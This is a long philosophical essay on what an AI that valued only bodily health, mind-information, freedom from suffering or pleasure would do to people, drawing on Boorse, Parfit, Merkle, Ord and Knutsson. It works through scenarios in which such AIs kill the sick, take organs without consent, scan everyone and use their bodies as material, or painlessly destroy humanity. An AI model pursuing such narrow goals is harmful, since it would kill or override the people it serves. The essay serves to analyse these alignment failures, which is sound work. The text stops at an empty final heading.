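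Hausman's position seems the most reasonable. Someone who adapts to paraplegia can have an excellent life, but her physical health has hardly changed, and she still cannot do some things that others can. We can therefore keep looking for a cure even if she is satisfied, without thinking that her paraplegia makes her life worth less. Successful adaptation does count against the strong claim that a life can go well only if the body works normally, and an AI that believed this claim would badly misjudge the lives of millions of people.

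### A healthy body that will never wake

One way to find out whether people value health for its own sake is the isolation test, which involves imagining health without everything it normally brings and judging whether it would still be worth having. Suppose a man's heart, lungs, kidneys and muscles work perfectly, but he will never be conscious again. He has no relatives who take comfort in his warmth, and nobody needs his organs. Is it good for him that his kidneys work?

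Most people would probably say it makes no difference to him. Some would disagree because they think a living human body deserves respect whatever its condition. But respect may only forbid us to damage the body, and that doesn't mean its working kidneys benefit anyone.

The example isn't perfect, because the man's brain is an internal part that doesn't work, so he is not healthy by Boorse's definition. A cleaner test compares two conscious women who live equally long and have the same experiences and abilities. One of them has a small dysfunction that never affects her. Such conditions exist. Boorse (2024) says that medicine recognises many harmless skin conditions, as well as countless diseases that cause no symptoms for most of their course. If the woman learned of her dysfunction, she might well want to be rid of it, but probably because she feared it would get worse. If she were certain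 that it never would, it is hard to see what she would gain from a cure.

The test has limits, because health might add something to a conscious life even if it is worth nothing alone. Some athletes also seem to enjoy their bodies' working well as an end in itself, though what they enjoy is partly the feeling and partly the activity. Physical health on its own still seems to have little value in both examples, and the main reason to value it is that, for people as they are now, nearly everything else depends on it. Whether a person could survive without a body depends on what a mind is.

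### An AI that valued only bodily health

An AI that maximised physical health would at least have a reason to keep bodies alive, but what it did with them would depend on how its goal measured health. If it wanted as little disease as possible, the quickest way would be to kill everyone. If it wanted the highest average health, it could kill the sick. If it wanted the most health in total, it would fill the available space with healthy bodies, and unless its goal specified *human* health, bacteria would take far fewer resources to produce. Boorse's definition of health applies to animals and plants as readily as to people.

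An AI that maximized total health might also treat people as raw material for one another. A woman with two healthy kidneys can live with one, and a patient with kidney failure would usually be healthier with one of hers than on dialysis. According to Boorse, a kidney donor has a medical disorder, but it is minor compared with kidney failure. The AI would therefore have a reason to take her kidney with or without her consent, and to take her heart and liver too if they would save enough other people. It would stop once it could grow organs more easily than take them, which a superintelligence could presumably do before long.

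The safest health goal for an AI would be for every person now alive to be free of disease. Boorse points out that this goal is limited, while "positive" health, such as greater strength or speed, has no upper limit. He adds that different kinds of positive health can conflict, since the best body for sprinting is not the best for weightlifting. An AI with the limited goal could largely achieve it and would have no use for the rest of the galaxy, except perhaps to make people's health slightly more secure.

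Few people would enjoy the care of an AI that valued only physical health. It would forbid alcohol, motorcycles, mountaineering and probably most travel. It would reverse sterilisations, because fertility is a normal function. It would keep everyone's nerves working, including the ones that carry pain, but how often people felt pain would matter only if the pain caused damage. Altering everyone's genes might also be easier than treating their diseases. Boorse accepts that, on his definition of disease, a genetic defect shared by the whole species is not a disease, so if no future human could see, blindness would eventually become normal.

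The AI would protect the brain as an organ, and would treat a stroke or a tumour at once. But a healthy brain only needs the ability to remember, not any particular memories. If the AI could erase everything a woman knew about her own life and leave her memory working normally, she would be as physically healthy as before.

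## The information that makes up a mind

A person's memories, character and skills are information stored in the physical structure of the brain. An AI that valued this information would protect people from dementia as well as from heart attacks, and it would not destroy a brain without first recording the information in it. Its reason for valuing the information would determine what it did with the brain afterwards.

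### The person as a pattern

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* defends "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern held in matter, not the matter itself. Atoms from food, air and water replace about 98% of the body's atoms every few years, yet the person remains. Cochlear implants suggest that the material need not be biological, since they let deaf people hear through electronics that do part of the nervous system's work.

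The atoms in a living body are gradually replaced, so nobody needs any particular atoms to survive. But this doesn't show that preserving the atoms' pattern is enough. A person might survive gradual replacement and yet not survive as a copy built all at once somewhere else.

In *Information-Theoretic Death*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle uses the pattern view to define death. He proposes that a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so badly disrupted that no one could recover them even in principle. He compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working at once, but the data survive on the disk, and with enough effort someone could repair it. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the data permanently, as cremation destroys the structures in a brain.

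Merkle reasons that the brain is a physical object and that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size, so a digital file could fully describe a mind, as an MP3 describes a piece of music. His definition of death sets a low bar for being alive, since a person is not dead as long as revival is *possible*, whether or not anyone ever attempts it. By this definition, someone whose heart has just stopped is probably still alive for at least several hours, because the brain's structure lasts that long. Cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains are in cold storage in the hope of revival, might count as alive for centuries. The Blog of the APA's *Cryonics survival and the irreversibility of death* (2024) calls this definition far more controversial than the legal one, partly because of what it implies about survival and identity.

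### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit gave the pattern view its best-known philosophical support in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and each half is enough to carry his memories and character. Two people wake up, and both remember his childhood. They can't both be him, because he was one person, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Strictly speaking, he has not survived. But if only one transplant had worked, we would say he had survived, and Parfit thought that a second success could hardly make the result as bad as death. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

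Parfit held that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matters. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a trait. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when a person has at least half as many links from one day to the next as nearly everyone has. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old man can be continuous with the boy he once was even if he remembers nothing of his boyhood. Parfit allowed these links to have any cause, including a machine that scans a man's body, destroys it and builds a replica on Mars out of new matter.

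If Parfit is right, an AI could give people everything that matters in survival without keeping their bodies, as long as it had a good enough copy of the pattern. That raises the question of how much there is to copy.

### How large the pattern is

The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, according to Gawrylewski in *The brain, solved*. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* puts the number of synapses at more than 100 trillion. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and that strength is closely related to their size.

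In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely the brain sets these strengths. They looked for places in a rat's hippocampus where one neuron's output fibre touches the same branch of another neuron twice. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size between them is a sign of imprecision. The smaller these differences are, the more sizes a synapse can reliably take. The number of bits it can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes.

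*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* puts the figure at 1.9 to 3.4 bits per dendritic spine, the small knob on which many synapses sit. That means about four to ten distinguishable sizes. Earlier estimates for the rat hippocampus ranged from about 2.7 to 4.7 bits. If we apply the newer figures to every synapse:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1.9 bits = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 24 terabytes (TB)

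10¹⁴ synapses × 3.4 bits = 3.4 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 43 TB

A few hard drives would hold that much. But a list of 100 trillion synapse strengths would not describe a person unless the file also recorded which neurons each synapse joins. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates how many bytes this takes. If the file groups the connections by neuron, each connection needs only the address of the neuron at its other end.

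| What the file records | Per synapse | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.9–3.4 bits | 24–43 TB |
| Which neuron is at the far end | 5 bytes | 500 TB |
| Which of that neuron's terminals | 2 bytes | 200 TB |
| Position in space, three coordinates | 12 bytes | 1,200 TB |

The addresses take more than ten times as much space as the connection strengths. A good programmer could shorten them, since neurons often connect to others nearby. Choosing one of the nearest million neurons takes 20 bits, instead of the 37 needed for the whole brain. Much of the wiring is presumably also common to all humans, so the part that makes someone a particular person would be smaller still.

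However, the calculation counts only synapses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the rules by which synapses change among what a faithful copy might need. The number of synapses is also uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers cases from 30 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each (30 trillion in total) to 138 billion neurons with 30,000 each (about 4,000 trillion).

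The rough figure of 540 TB per person covers only strengths and addresses, but it still helps estimate how much material an AI would need for storage. Eight billion people would need about 4.3 × 10²⁴ bytes. DNA can store two bits per unit, so roughly ten kilograms of it would hold the data for everyone. That is far more than the few milligrams Turchin allowed for information about humanity, but only about the weight of a one-year-old child.

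### What scientists can read from a brain

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain think modelling one is still out of reach. They expect a fully checked map of a young zebrafish's brain next, and a map of part of a mouse's.

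Princeton University (2025) reported a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Researchers had recorded the activity of its neurons while the mouse watched short video clips, so the data cover both the neurons' connections and their activity. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* gives the totals as 523 million synapses and 1.6 petabytes, or about 3 million bytes per synapse. At that rate, mapping a human brain would produce some 300 million terabytes of data before software could reduce them to the few hundred terabytes of the pattern.

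Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first map of a roundworm's nervous system to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. A superintelligence with its own industry might do this easily, but it would still have to know what to record.

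Some researchers doing such work aim for an emulation, a running computer copy of a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from a simulation, which may produce the same behaviour by different means. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. An AI that kept only people's letters, photographs and messages could therefore build convincing imitations of them even though it had lost most of the pattern.

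### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

Long-term memories seem to last without continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients can still recall these memories afterwards. But cooling also makes many dendritic spines on mature neurons in the hippocampus disappear, and they grow back in the same places on rewarming, which suggests that the spines are not the only store. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

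In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Several questions concerned a brain preserved perfectly with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature.

| Claim | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory lies mainly in connections and their strengths | 70.5% agreed |
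| Someone could in principle read at least one memory from a static snapshot of the brain | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| A preserved brain would keep enough information to decode some memories | Median probability 41% |
| Someone could in theory make an emulation from a preserved brain | Median probability 40% |
| The same, with earlier recordings from that animal's brain cells | Median probability 62% |

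The 41% is a poor summary because the answers cluster around 10% and 75%. The field is closer to having two camps than to sharing a moderate doubt. The sample is also weak, since only 33 of the 273 invited memory specialists and 279 of the 3,830 other invited neuroscientists replied. People who take brain preservation seriously may have been more willing to spend twenty minutes on the survey, and one of its authors works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people for possible revival. The median answer was 30% among the specialists and 50% among the others, but with so few specialists this difference could be chance.

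The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125. A superintelligence might produce one much sooner, but it could not recover information that the preserved brain had lost. The jump from 40% to 62% would therefore give an AI that cared about getting the pattern right good reason to study living brains at work before it took any apart.

### Why anyone would value the information

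People want to preserve the information in a mind for different reasons. An essay on the Brain Preservation Foundation's website describes its writer's mother, a Christian, who would gladly have preserved her memories for her children but would not have wanted to be revived. She valued the information as a unique record, whereas people who sign up for cryonics usually value it because they hope to be revived from it.

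One can also value information for its own sake. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who developed information ethics, treats everything that exists as an informational object with at least minimal worth, which stronger claims can override. He calls the destruction or corruption of such objects "entropy" (not the entropy of physics) and considers it a kind of evil. An AI would need to interpret this idea carefully. If it simply counted the bits left after compression, it would value a file of random noise more than a brain scan of the same length, because noise has no regularities that would allow it to be compressed.

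| Why the information matters | A second copy | A stored copy that never runs | A partly damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries a person | A backup, or another person once it runs | Does nobody any good | Depends on how much memory and character remain |
| It is a unique record | A backup only | As good as a living brain, and safer | Loses whatever no other source contains |
| It has worth as information | Adds worth if each object counts, but not if only content does | Keeps its full worth | The damage is bad in itself |

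Suppose the AI copied a woman's brain last night and considers killing her today. If it values her as a record, killing her would lose only one day's memories, and it could avoid that by scanning her again first. If it values the person she is, Parfit's argument implies that her death would matter much less than usual if the copy soon wakes up. But once the copy has run for a year, there are two people with different memories and plans, and killing either would destroy something the other doesn't have.

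Damage is harder to judge. A woman who forgets ten years of her life is still there, but one who keeps every fact she ever learned and loses all her affections and intentions may not be. Merkle's definition depends only on whether someone could recover her memory and personality, and it doesn't specify how much of each would be enough. Parfit's "at least half" applies to ordinary changes from day to day, and nobody knows how to count the links. *Defining Death* suggests that death is the irreversible loss of the information in the brain *that the person values*. Under that definition, she could at least say which losses would be fatal. An AI might also fill the gaps with plausible inventions, as the model of the diary would, and leave her unable to tell that anything was wrong.

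We can apply the isolation test to the stored copy by imagining a perfect file of a stranger's mind on a probe that has left the galaxy, where nobody will ever run or read it. It is hard to say what good the file does there, though some people might feel slight regret if a rock destroyed the probe, as they might over a lost play that no one would have read. The pattern seems to matter mainly because of the life someone leads with it or the use others make of it.

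### Scanning everyone and using the bodies

In the hardest case, an AI scans every living person, stores the files and uses the bodies as material. With current methods, the scan itself would kill them, because mapping a brain requires preserving it with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each one.

An AI that valued minds only as unique records would permit this as soon as its scans were good enough. It might even hurry, because about 155,000 people die each day and their memories are lost, and living people forget things too. According to The Transmitter, brains have to balance stable storage against updating old memories with new learning, so a living brain keeps overwriting its own record. The AI might still let people keep living so that they could form new memories. But emulations could form new memories too, and the AI would have no reason to make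 those memories pleasant.

An AI that valued information for its own sake, but counted only the content of minds, would also permit turning bodies, forests and cities into raw material. Floridi's theory is less permissive because it treats these as informational objects too, and turning them into raw material destroys them. But the theory allows their worth to be overridden, so an AI with a sufficiently ambitious project could still claim to have a better use for them.

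Only an AI that valued the information because it carries people would have a strong reason to object. The continuity that Parfit cared about needs someone who later remembers, intends and believes, and a file does none of these things until it runs. This AI could accept the scan only if it meant to run everyone afterwards and was right that an emulation continues the person. Even a sincere plan to run people later would be unsafe. Delay does not damage a file, so an AI that always had a more urgent use for its computers could postpone everyone's revival for ever, and nobody would have died by Merkle's definition.

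### Replies from those who think a copy is someone else

Many philosophers deny that a person could survive by having their mind uploaded. Eric Olson, for example, argues that each of us is a living human animal. A computer file is not an animal, so on his view the person dies when the scanner destroys the body, whatever happens to the file.

Duplication raises the same worry without relying on Olson's theory. Suppose the scanner leaves the woman unharmed, and the AI then tells her that it has a perfect copy of her and can now use her body for carbon. She would not be reassured. It is hard to see how destroying her during the scan, instead of a minute later, would allow her to survive.

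Parfit considered a similar case, in which the man on Earth survives the scan but has only a few days to live, while his replica on Mars is healthy. He thought the man's prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, and that our horror comes from a false belief in a deeper fact about who we are. He may be right, but he has to show that a very strong reaction is mistaken. The man in his example was also dying anyway, while the woman beside the machine could have had forty more years in her own body, in addition to whatever life her copy had.

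An AI that cared about people could decide what to do without settling this dispute. If Olson is right, scanning everyone would kill eight billion people, whereas if Parfit is right, leaving them in their bodies would deprive the AI of a planet and less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Unless it were almost certain that Parfit was right, it should leave people where they are and perhaps offer scanning to those who want it.

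### Replies from those who think a mind has to run

Supporters of the pattern view have often said that a stored pattern is not enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Merkle quotes, identified himself with "the pattern and the process" in his head and body, and thought he would survive if the process did. According to an essay from IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, the information in a brain *is* the person, but someone is alive only if the brain can process that information now or consciousness can resume later. Merkle's comparison with an MP3 suggests the same, since an MP3 produces music only when someone plays it.

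One reply is that we still care about patients when their brains pause. *Defining Death* gives the example of cardiac arrest, in which life can stop briefly without the loss of the information that the person values. But doctors try to save such patients because they might wake up. If we knew that a patient would remain paused forever, it would be hard to say how keeping her brain intact benefited her. So the two sides differ less than they seem to. A stored mind matters, at least for its own sake, to the extent that it has a real chance of running.

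Running the files may not produce minds either. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, and that a simulated mind likewise wouldn't understand or feel anything. If he was right, an AI that replaced all eight billion people with emulations would leave no people in the world. Someone who thinks an emulation copies the brain's causal workings as well as its behaviour will find the comparison unconvincing, but no brain map has yet provided a way to test whether Searle was right.

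If he was wrong, the files could endanger the people in them. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that occasionally runs emulations of humans in a controlled setting, and they expect such endings to be mostly unhappy. An AI that valued only the accuracy of the pattern would have no reason to make them happier. If it scanned a woman in severe pain, a faithful emulation would wake up in the same pain, and relieving that pain would mean changing the pattern.

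## Freedom from suffering

If an emulation woke up in severe pain, an AI that cared about suffering would relieve the pain, even if that meant changing the emulation's pattern. The same concern would give the AI a reason not to let people starve, freeze or burn, whether or not they were healthy or useful. It is less obvious that this concern would give the AI a reason to keep them alive.

### Why suffering seems bad in itself

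Imagine a surgeon who operates on a woman using a drug that paralyses her and erases her memory of the operation but does not relieve pain. She is in agony for an hour, recovers fully and never finds out. The pain does not serve as a warning and has no lasting effect. Nearly everyone would still say that the hour was bad for her and that the surgeon should have used an anaesthetic. The isolation test gives a much clearer result here than it did for a working kidney or an unread file.

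Suffering seems to be bad because of how it feels. Philosophers call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience its valence. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) finds it plausible that unpleasant experiences are bad for whoever has them.

People sometimes choose to suffer. A mountaineer accepts cold and exhaustion to reach the summit, but she would probably be glad to feel less cold, so her choice shows only that suffering can be worth enduring for a goal. A widow who would refuse a pill that ended her grief is a harder case, because she may think grief is the right response to her husband's death. Hardly anyone would refuse relief from a toothache for a similar reason.

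### Whether preventing suffering comes first

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that suffering is bad, and he made the further claim that it matters more than happiness. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which he wrote that suffering appeals to us directly for help, whereas nothing calls on us in the same way to make a contented man happier. He also denied that one man's pleasure could outweigh another man's pain.

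Negative utilitarianism turns this priority into a complete moral theory, in which the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Ord writes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that he knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* replies by listing academics who have defended it or a similar view. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, accepts that happiness is good but holds that the duty to relieve suffering is stronger than any duty to promote happiness. Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, gives first priority to extreme suffering. David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, believes that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

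These views differ in strength, and Ord sorts them into four versions:

| Version | Can happiness outweigh a pinprick? | Can it outweigh prolonged torture? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No, because happiness counts for nothing | No |
| Lexical | No, because happiness only breaks ties | No |
| Threshold | Yes | No |
| Weak | Yes | Yes, but it takes more happiness than suffering |

Pearce's remark about Auschwitz fits the threshold version, which many people find attractive. Ord's objection to it starts from a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If no pain in the series is infinitely worse than the next, then agony is only some finite number of times worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so a great deal more could outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that a barely noticeable change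 somewhere in the series makes an infinite difference. That is awkward, though Ord admits that someone could accept it. His argument also does not refute Popper's other point, that a stranger's happiness, however great, does not compensate a victim of torture.

Knutsson defends the more radical position that happiness has no value of its own because no experience is better than neutral. He reports that even after major accomplishments, he mainly felt relief. Most people would describe their best moments differently, and Knutsson grants that the disagreement may be about how we choose to label experiences.

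### People who cannot feel pain

Pain is a sensation that usually warns of injury. Suffering is the unpleasant state that pain normally causes, but grief, fear and despair can cause it too. An AI that confused the two might try to abolish pain, which a few people already live without.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. At four, she broke a bone in her foot. Because she did not react as a child in pain would, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot.

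Larger samples suggest that such injuries are typical. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* covers 181 patients, of whom 75% had mutilated themselves and 64% had broken bones or deformed joints. But these patients had a form of the condition that also prevents sweating, and 75% had an intellectual disability, so the lack of pain may not explain all the injuries. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, nearly 20% of children with this form used to die before the age of three, though overheating also seriously endangers them.

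Pain is therefore very useful, but suffering may not be the only way to protect people from injury. By the age of five, the British girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, and because the sight of blood upset her. A superintelligence could presumably give people a better warning of injury than these.

Some pain serves no useful purpose. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had never felt ordinary pain but developed lasting neuropathic pain after childbirth. This kind of pain comes from nerve damage, so it can continue when there is no injury to protect. An AI could remove her pain without putting her in danger.

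People who feel no physical pain can still suffer. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* reports on five people of normal intelligence who felt the full range of emotions, including painful ones. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends the common view that pain is unpleasant by its nature. It points out that this condition does not show whether pain could occur without being unpleasant, because people who have it do not feel pain.

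### People whom pain does not bother

Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often hold out another part of the body for more. The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that they feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. If he was right, the sensation of pain is not bad in itself, because these patients have it and do not suffer.

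The best measurements come from a 1988 study in which Berthier and colleagues gave three patients electric shocks of increasing strength. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that the patients first called the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five other people. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600% greater for the patients. They seemed to recognise pain at roughly the usual point but not to mind it.

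Griffith and Kind doubt that such patients feel pain. Many of the patients have trouble understanding speech. One woman said a prick hurt only after the examiner had asked whether it did, and then wondered whether the pain was in her heart. Two others remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they had not felt it. These are good reasons for caution, but some patients without language problems also describe what they feel as pain, and people on morphine often report that their pain is still there but no longer troubles them.

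The philosopher Colin Klein offers another explanation in *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015). He thinks the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. This fits the 1988 study, whose patients also reacted weakly or not at all when someone threatened to punch them or held a needle to their eyes. If Klein is right, the patients' attitude to their pain has changed, but the pain itself may be normal.

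The evidence, which comes from very few patients, therefore tends to suggest that the sensation of pain is not bad in itself. It does not settle whether what is bad is a separate feeling of unpleasantness or the person's minding the pain. An AI that only wanted people not to mind pain could damage everyone's brain in the same way, so that they would still be injured by burns but would not mind them.

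### What a superintelligence could prevent or cause

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the possibility of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. It cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered terribly, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

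A superintelligence with no rivals could prevent almost any such outcome. Sotala and Gloor fear that without one, competition might produce misery that nobody wanted. For example, if anxious emulations worked harder than contented ones, firms that ran contented ones might go out of business. People might also create conscious characters for violent games, or keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. Sotala and Gloor also mention the argument that people who cause suffering are usually lazy rather than cruel, so better technology may remove their motive, as meat grown from cells could replace factory farms. They accept that this gives some reason for hope but no guarantee.

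A superintelligence could also cause suffering itself, even without malice. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI might build workers that felt pain if this was the most efficient way to control them. It might simulate people, or the whole history of life, in enough detail that the simulated creatures suffered. An AI that cared only about human beings could do these things to other minds while treating people well. Even an AI trying to maximise happiness might use suffering robots to settle space sooner, since by one estimate every second of delay loses 10¹⁴ potential lives.

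An indifferent AI could cause suffering by accident in the programs it creates to do its work, but nobody knows how likely this is, because nobody knows which systems can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, few of these programs could suffer. If simple learning processes are enough, the amount of suffering could be enormous.

A nearly aligned AI could be worse than an indifferent one. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams, and an AI that gave too much weight to such values might deliberately preserve suffering. A small fault might also cause an AI with an accurate description of everything people value to pursue the exact opposite. Caring about suffering can also be dangerous, because a rival could force concessions from the AI by threatening to create suffering.

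### An AI that only minimised suffering

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Popper, describes a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so a ruler who had to minimise suffering would have to use it. Philosophers now call this the world-destruction argument, and a superintelligence would make such a weapon much more plausible.

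The argument also applies to an AI that gives happiness some weight. Suppose the rest of a woman's life will contain 100 units of joy (*J*) and 10 units of suffering (*S*), and that the AI counts each unit of suffering *w* times as heavily as a unit of joy. It will value the rest of her life at

*V* = *J* − *wS* = 100 − 10*w*

This is negative once *w* is more than 10, and the AI would then prefer her to die painlessly. If killing her causes *c* units of suffering, the AI will still prefer it as long as −*wc* > *J* − *wS*, or

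*c* < *S* − *J*/*w*

| Weight on suffering | Value of the rest of her life | Suffering the AI would inflict to kill her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | None, since it wants her alive |
| 5 | 50 | None, since it wants her alive |
| 10 | 0 | None, since it is indifferent |
| 12 | −20 | Up to 1.7 units |
| 50 | −400 | Up to 8 units |
| Only suffering counts | −10 | Up to 10 units |

The last column supports Smart's remark that a man's future toothaches and illnesses will usually outweigh the brief misery of a stiletto in his back.

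Ord points out that joy and suffering have no natural common unit, and that the most sensible scale is how much each affects a person's own well-being. On that scale the woman's future is worth 90 to her, and an AI that gave suffering a weight of 12 would kill her to spare her suffering that she would gladly accept. Even an AI with a lower weight would interfere in everyday life. If everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, an AI with a weight of 10 would score the exchange at 10 − 50 = −40 and try to stop it. It would have to ban much exercise, study and work. This is a serious objection to giving suffering extra weight within a single life, although it doesn't apply when one person suffers so that another can be happy.

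### Replies to the world-destruction argument

Ord reports that Popper meant minimising suffering as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and never as a test of right action. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Popper's own view, and his rule is sensible advice for a government. But it would not restrain an AI whose only goal was to reduce suffering.

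Another answer is that a superintelligence could cure suffering without killing anyone. In the example, an AI that gives suffering a weight of 12 would want the woman alive once it had cut her suffering below 8.3 units. If it cut her suffering to one unit, the rest of her life would be worth 88, compared with zero if it killed her. So a moderate weight on suffering is much less dangerous in an AI that can relieve most of it. But if only suffering counts, death scores zero, and no cured life can score higher. Knutsson discusses a paradise whose inhabitants still suffer mildly and briefly, and negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill them all.

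Killing everyone might also fail to minimise suffering. Knutsson notes that killing only humans would leave wild animals suffering, that creatures able to suffer might evolve again, and that humans might one day relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. These are decent reasons for a human ruler not to use the weapon, but a superintelligence could kill the animals too, prevent life from returning and deal with suffering elsewhere without human help. Knutsson adds that anyone with unusual goals benefits from compromising with other people, but this reason would weaken as the AI needed their cooperation less.

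Knutsson's main reply is that ordinary utilitarianism, which counts joy and suffering equally, also recommends killing under some conditions. If the rest of everyone's life contained 8 units of joy and 10 of suffering, the rest of each life would be worth −2, and painlessly killing everyone would be right if nothing better was possible. Utilitarianism could also justify killing people with excellent lives to replace them with happier minds. Knutsson observes that an AI with such values might use people "as raw material or fuel" for its larger project.

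He is right about this. An AI that maximised total happiness would not be a safe alternative, and it might soon be able to create happier minds than ours. But the shared fault still counts against both theories, because people would be in danger from either AI. Knutsson also suggests that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. The woman with 100 units of joy ahead of her is not attacking anyone, and unlike the animal, she can say that she wants to live.

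*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to take account of this. Häyry replaces the single aim of reducing suffering with two needs: not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy overwhelmed. When meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, he postpones the decision until a fuller ethical analysis is done. An AI that followed his theory could not treat killing the woman as simple relief, because killing her would override what she wants for her own life. This is probably the best repair available, but the protection comes from her autonomy, and an AI that respected her autonomy would also have to let her refuse a painkiller.

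## Comfort and joy

An AI that only minimised suffering would have no reason not to kill people painlessly. The woman's future was worth having because of the 100 units of joy in it, so an AI that valued joy would have a reason to keep her alive.

### The case for hedonism

Hedonism is the view that pleasant experience is the only thing good for people in itself, and unpleasant experience the only thing bad. Anything else benefits people only through the experiences it brings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, hedonism implies that even a Nobel Prize makes the winner's life better only because it causes pleasure or something similar.

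There are good reasons to hold this view. If a friend asks the woman why she wants strong legs, she may answer that she loves walking in the mountains. If the friend then asks why she wants to do something she loves, she has little left to explain. The isolation test also supports this view. An hour she spends lying in the sun, completely happy, is good for her even if she then forgets it and it changes nothing else in her life.

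Hedonism also explains why a working kidney and an unread file did badly in the same test. Neither gives anyone an experience.

### Comfort without joy

Comfort is a feeling of calm, ease and safety, whereas joy is more intense and often comes with effort or surprise. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a man called Stoicus who wants only peace and quiet, gets them, and never feels sensory pleasure or pain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds it plausible that his life goes very well. A hedonist can agree only by counting his calm as a pleasure, and then "pleasure" covers feelings as different as the calm of a quiet evening and the thrill of a last-minute goal. An AI told to maximise pleasure would have to decide which of these feelings to produce.

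Few people are like Stoicus. In one experiment, participants spent fifteen minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. *Is thinking really aversive?* points out that 57% never pressed it and only 17% pressed it more than twice, so most coped well with the quiet. But *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports that 88.6% of participants tried at least one shock when they were offered a choice of shocks. They least often chose the medium shock, the only one they had felt before, which suggests curiosity more than a wish to escape boredom. Many people would probably grow restless in luxury too, although it differs from a bare room.

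### Wanting and liking

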